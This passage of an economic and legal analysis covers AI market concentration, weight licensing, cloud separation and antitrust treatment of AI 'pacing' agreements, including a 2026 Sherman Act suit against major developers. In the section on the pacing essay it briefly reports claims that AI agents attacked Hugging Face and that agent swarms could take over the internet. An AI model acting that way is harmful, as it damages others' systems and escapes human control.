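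Access to computing power is harder to arrange. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest requiring cloud companies to serve all developers on equal terms at public prices. American courts rarely order a firm to deal with its rivals, so this would probably require a new law. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* calls the goal "compute neutrality" and proposes a nationalised supply as a last resort. Equal terms would help developers that have no cloud partner but would also end the discounts that make partnerships attractive. In Sutton's theory, cheaper computing power would not increase the number of developers at the frontier.

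### Forced sharing of weights

Compulsory licensing would make a developer share its model weights with competitors for a fee set by a regulator. This suits a non-rival asset well in one respect, because competitors can use the weights without taking them away from the owner. But it also weakens the developer's ability to exclude others from using the weights, which it relies on to earn the money for its next model.

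A regulator could try to protect the developer by delaying the licence. If the market stays the same size and a model's revenue falls by 3.2 log points a year, the model earns 55 percent of its lifetime revenue in the first three months and 96 percent in the first year. A licence after three months would therefore put almost half of the revenue at risk. A licence after a year would put only about 4 percent at risk, but rivals would receive a model that few customers still want. If the market instead grows as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the model earns only 67 to 78 percent in the first year, so a licence at that point would still put 22 to 33 percent at risk. A high enough fee would compensate the developer, but it would also keep small rivals out.

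Sharing the weights also makes theft more likely. If each company that holds them has a 5 percent chance of having them stolen in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft among five companies is about 23 percent. The true figure could be higher, since thieves would choose the company with the worst security. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and whoever has them can train away the safeguards against misuse.

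Requiring a developer to sell access over the internet is safer than requiring it to hand over the weights, because the weights stay on its servers. Rivals could still distil the model. A duty to serve everyone also conflicts with restricting a dangerous model to trusted customers. The rule would need a security exception, which a developer could use as an excuse to refuse a competitor.

### Separating clouds from models, and regulating both

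A 1906 law barred American railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, to stop them favouring their own businesses over other shippers. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the same principle to cloud companies and AI models. They argue that a rule separating the businesses is easier to enforce than one requiring equal treatment, since a regulator only has to check what a company owns.

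Ramzanali proposes a version that would require Alphabet to sell Google Cloud and its chip business, and Microsoft to spin off its cloud, Azure. Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in AI companies, and SpaceX would have to undo its merger with xAI or give up its planned data centres in space. He cites IBM as a precedent. Under pressure from antitrust suits, it began selling software separately from its computers in 1969. That decision helped create the software industry, although IBM was not broken up.

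Separation would cut OpenAI and Anthropic off from some of their largest investors, but they would keep their customers and weights. Ramzanali thinks this would be healthy, because cloud companies that profit from selling computing power have reason to finance too much AI. If he is wrong about overinvestment, separation could reduce the number of frontier developers. Google's models would also lose a cost advantage, since Google would have to pay another company's profit margin on its computing.

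Narechania and Sitaraman also consider regulating AI as a utility, like electricity or telephones. Scale would be an advantage, because one large supplier could spread its costs over all users while the regulator limited its prices. The regulator would have to know how fast models lose value. If it assumed they depreciate like ordinary software, it would initially let the $1 billion model in the earlier example earn only about an eighth of what its investors require, and firms would have no financial reason to train another. Price regulation looks more practical for cloud computing, because servers last for years.

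### Is it too early to intervene?

Critics of intervention can point out that a regulator in 2023 would have designed its rules around OpenAI, which has since lost its lead. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, asks the authorities to rely on clear rules, precedent and evidence. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dissented from part of the FTC's study of cloud partnerships and stressed AI's potential for innovation and growth. He was an ordinary commissioner then. A year later he was examining hiring deals as chairman, so optimism about AI evidently doesn't rule out enforcement.

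Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's basic structure is stable even though its products change, and that waiting gives large companies time to entrench themselves. They are right about chips and cloud computing, where the same firms have led for years, but their argument is weaker for models. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier and saw only a limited role for competition policy there. The case for acting early is strongest for mergers, because an authority can wait to act against a developer that is growing on its own, but it can rarely reassemble a team that has dispersed after a merger.

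### Who buys the losers after a bust?

Wheeler warns that a crash would let dominant firms absorb their rivals, but says regulators could prevent this by acting first. American railways are a discouraging precedent. They consolidated after a financial panic in 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

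Merger law is most lenient in a crash, because American and European authorities may let a firm buy a failing competitor if the competitor's assets would otherwise leave the market and no other buyer would harm competition less. A failing AI developer has little time to find another buyer, since its best model would soon be obsolete and its researchers could leave even sooner. A large company might not need to buy the developer at all, since it could hire the researchers.

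Data centres, like railway track, survive their owner's bankruptcy. Ramzanali wants the government to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, which would give new developers somewhere to train models. Open-weight models would survive too, and Princeton CITP suggests that later innovators could build on them, but someone would have to pay for the regular updates the models need to stay useful.

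### Licences as a barrier to entry

Rules meant to make AI safer can also protect the firms that already sell it. In June 2026, a US executive order set up a voluntary framework for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes the result as licensing in practice.

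Licensing paperwork alone would not keep anyone out of frontier AI. If a licence costs $100 million and a final training run costs $3.8 billion, the fixed-cost formula gives about 1 percent fewer developers. The same licence would double the cost for a company that trains a model for $100 million. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that regulation can create such barriers. Exempting less capable models would avoid most of the problem for small developers.

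Delay matters more at the frontier. A model that comes out 30 days late starts with about 23 percent less market share, unless its rivals have to wait as long. An established developer can sell its older models in the meantime, while a newcomer has to pay for staff and chips with no revenue. The newcomer is also less likely to know the officials who decide. A fixed deadline and published criteria would reduce that disadvantage, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

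## May rival developers agree to slow down for safety?

Under a pacing agreement, rival developers limit how fast they advance AI capabilities. In Gan's model, three developers that slow down together reduce the risk of catastrophe about four times as much as one that slows down alone. But a competition lawyer might see the same agreement as a conspiracy to hold back a better product.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

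Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Because almost any contract restrains trade a little, the Supreme Court has since 1911 applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The section covers agreements, not decisions a company makes alone. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model doesn't violate Section 1, and neither would a rival's independent decision to do the same.

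Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by their effects, under what lawyers call the rule of reason:

1. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants can then show that it also has benefits for competition, such as a product that none of them could offer alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefits.

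Step 2 is the difficult one for AI developers. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, and that was a question for Congress. Developers who say that racing makes AI dangerous are making a similar argument. They could reply that safety is part of what their customers buy, but that wouldn't address harm to people who aren't customers.

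Authorities have also acted against agreements about the pace of technical progress. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. In both cases faster progress would have made the public safer, so an agreement among AI developers to slow down for safety would have a stronger justification, but it would restrain the same kind of competition.

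Early legal research on this problem for AI looked mainly at Europe. Hua and Belfield (2021), in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, examined proposed forms of cooperation under EU competition law. One was OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and help it instead, if that project came close to building human-level AI first. EU law can allow a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A promise to stop competing would have trouble meeting the last condition.

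The table shows how an American court would probably treat different kinds of cooperation.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share the results of safety tests | Judged by its effects, low risk | The results reveal what a rival is about to release |
| Adopt common safety standards | Judged by its effects, moderate risk | The standards shut out a competitor |
| Limit computing power or the growth of capabilities | High risk, and a court might condemn it with little analysis | Customers get worse models than competition would have produced |
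| Fix prices or divide customers | Illegal outright | No safety argument would help |

Developers can reduce the danger in the first row by sending test results to an independent body that publishes only what others need to know. The danger from standards is harder to reduce because industry insiders usually write them. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. They cited fire safety, but a jury found that they had restrained trade.

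### From an essay to a lawsuit

The debate began with cooperation on security. In August 2026, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to ensure that antitrust law doesn't deter legitimate work on AI security risks. Earlier that year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in a version of the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

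On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something more ambitious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
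- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

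Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in a federal court in California. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They want an injunction and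 triple damages on behalf of all paying subscribers.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition.

To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and supporting the same idea in public is not necessarily a promise to act on it. Altman's reply was about giving the public confidence in safety, which a developer could do without limiting its pace. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it shows that the companies were working together, but joint work on safety tests would be much easier to defend than a joint limit on the pace of development. The complaint contains no internal documents that could show which of these the companies were working on.

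The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something. Suppose a slowdown made subscriptions worth $1 a month less to 20 million people for six months. The loss would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. But if the companies talked about slowing down and still released the same models on the same dates, subscribers would have no loss to recover. The court had not certified a class by 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*), so the case then covered only the four named subscribers.

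### The government's response

President Trump rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". But on 29 September he and leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

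Commitments on safety teams and auditors carry less antitrust risk than a pacing agreement because they don't limit how fast a company improves its models. A president's approval doesn't necessarily make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The companies said that government officials had known and approved, but the court held that this gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorised it.

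AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

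By the end of November, Amodei was asking Congress to set the limits itself. His second essay on pacing outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and it took its other recent steps, including delaying its next model, without waiting for rivals to agree. OpenAI also wants to pace, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). If each company slows down on its own, neither needs an antitrust exemption.

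### Does antitrust law need to change?

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November how the law should treat rivals that coordinate for safety reasons on the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful.

Those who want to leave the law alone argue that courts can already tell real safety work from a cartel. One expert suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety problems under existing law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests. This is convincing for test results and standards, but less so for limits on pace, because the engineers' case suggests that a court might refuse to consider the main argument for such limits. *Buist*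 also shows how quickly a discussion can lead to a lawsuit, so a cautious company might avoid even harmless meetings.

Guidance could make those meetings legally safer. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may reply in a business review letter saying whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC can give a similar advisory opinion. Both are faster than legislation and easier to withdraw when technology changes. But a letter doesn't bind a judge or stop customers from suing, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. It also can't authorise something the law forbids. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts warned that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition for other social benefits. Another wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

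An exemption passed by Congress would protect developers much better, including against private lawsuits. Congress passed one in 2015 that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Existing law also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and the government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

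Opponents point to industries that have used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. How strong this objection is depends on what an exemption covers. Amodei originally asked for a waiver for certain conversations, which might not permit an agreement to slow down. The broad exemption that Law360 describes would permit one, and would let private companies decide how much progress customers get. A safer version would cover only named activities, require the companies to publish their agreements, and expire after a year or two.

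Others think only the government should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A law would also bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, and developers that obey the law would not be conspiring with each other.

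The main objection to government control is that it might be slow and clumsy. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, told critics that an approval agency would create long queues of models waiting for tests and handicap the United States against China. Queues would be less of a problem if the law limited how fast companies develop AI, without requiring an official to approve each release. The objection about China applies just as much to a private agreement that Chinese developers don't join.

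Guidance therefore looks sufficient for shared tests and most safety standards, if outsiders can see what the companies agree to. A limit on the pace of development needs a law, because it mainly benefits people who might be harmed by AI, many of whom are not customers, and courts applying the Sherman Act have little room to count that benefit. Customers also have some reason to worry about such a limit, since the cartel in Zhang and colleagues' simulation released models less often than competing developers did.

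### How a joint slowdown helps the leaders

*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) cites critics who say a slowdown could consolidate the power of the leading developers just as others were catching up. Whether this happens depends on two opposing effects. Leaders that slow down together stop making each other's models obsolete, but they also give everyone outside the agreement time to catch up.

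The OpenRouter estimates suggest that the first effect is large. Under the decay formula, a frontier model keeps about 6 percent of its original share after a year if its rivals advance at their usual pace, but would keep about 25 percent if they all advanced at half that pace.

This doesn't mean that the members of an agreement would earn four times as much. They mostly take customers from one another, so slowing down together changes their combined revenue much less than it changes the life of each model. Their main gain is that they have to spend less on new ones. Suppose the members earn $130 billion a year and spend $40 billion on capabilities research, which they cut by half. With a 60 percent margin on sales, the $20 billion they save makes up for

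20 ÷ 0.6 = $33 billion

of lost revenue, or about a quarter of their total. They might save less at first if they have already signed long contracts for computing power, unless they can use the spare chips to serve customers.

The revenue they lose depends on how quickly outsiders catch up. Let p be the members' pace as a fraction of the normal one, and f the fraction of outsiders' progress that depends on the members' progress, for example through distillation. If outsiders previously kept up with the frontier at a constant distance, then

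months to catch up = lead in months ÷ ((1 − p) × (1 − f)).

The table gives the results for a six-month lead.

| How much outsiders depend on the members (f) | Members at half pace | Members stop completely |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0) | 12 months | 6 months |
| For half of their progress (0.5) | 24 months | 12 months |
| For most of their progress (0.8) | 60 months | 30 months |

Outsiders that depend on the members for everything (f = 1) never catch up, because they slow down just as much. Nobody has measured f for today's followers. Moonshot and Z.AI do a lot of their own research, which suggests f is well below 1, but the reported effect of distillation safeguards on Z.AI suggests it is above 0.

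Suppose the members start with 80 percent of a market of constant size and slow to half pace. If f is 0 and customers respond to capability as they do on OpenRouter, the members' share falls to about 66 percent after six months and 49 percent after a year. After about eight and a half months, they are losing revenue faster than they are saving on research. This takes about 17 months if f is 0.5, or if f is 0 but customers are half as sensitive to capability, as large companies with long contracts might be. These estimates leave out any new spending that better models would have attracted, so the losses would probably overtake the savings sooner.

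A short slowdown is therefore likely to help the leaders, especially if their strongest competitors join it, while a long one helps outsiders that have their own ideas and enough chips. Restrictions on chips and distillation shift the advantage back towards the leaders by slowing outsiders down. Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination with China. Doing both would protect American developers' lead and reduce the risk that a slowdown lets a less careful country take the lead.

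Some of the outsiders' costs also fall without help from the leaders. If training compute keeps getting about 25 percent cheaper and software efficiency keeps tripling each year, then after a one-year stop at the frontier, an outsider could match the leaders' models for a quarter of the original cost (0.75 ÷ 3). A run that cost $3.8 billion would cost about $950 million. The saving would be smaller if much of the efficiency gain normally comes from the developers that stopped.

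### Speed limits, ceilings and cheating

The form of the limit determines which members gain. If every developer has to halve its rate of progress, the leader stays ahead and competitors have fewer chances to overtake it. If the agreement instead caps model capability, the leader has to wait at the cap while the others catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably prefer the first form, and a developer a few months behind would prefer the second.

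Members of an agreement would also be tempted to cheat, since a three-month lead roughly doubles a model's sales. Embedded evaluators could detect cheating, which would make a safety agreement more credible. They would also make a cartel more credible, which is another reason to have them report to the public or a government rather than only to the companies.

A ceiling protects the leader's position less than a speed limit does, but lifting it could be dangerous because several developers could start again from almost the same point. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes the fewest precautions when they are close behind. A ceiling that rises slowly, with safety checks at each step, would avoid some of this danger without giving the leader a permanent advantage.
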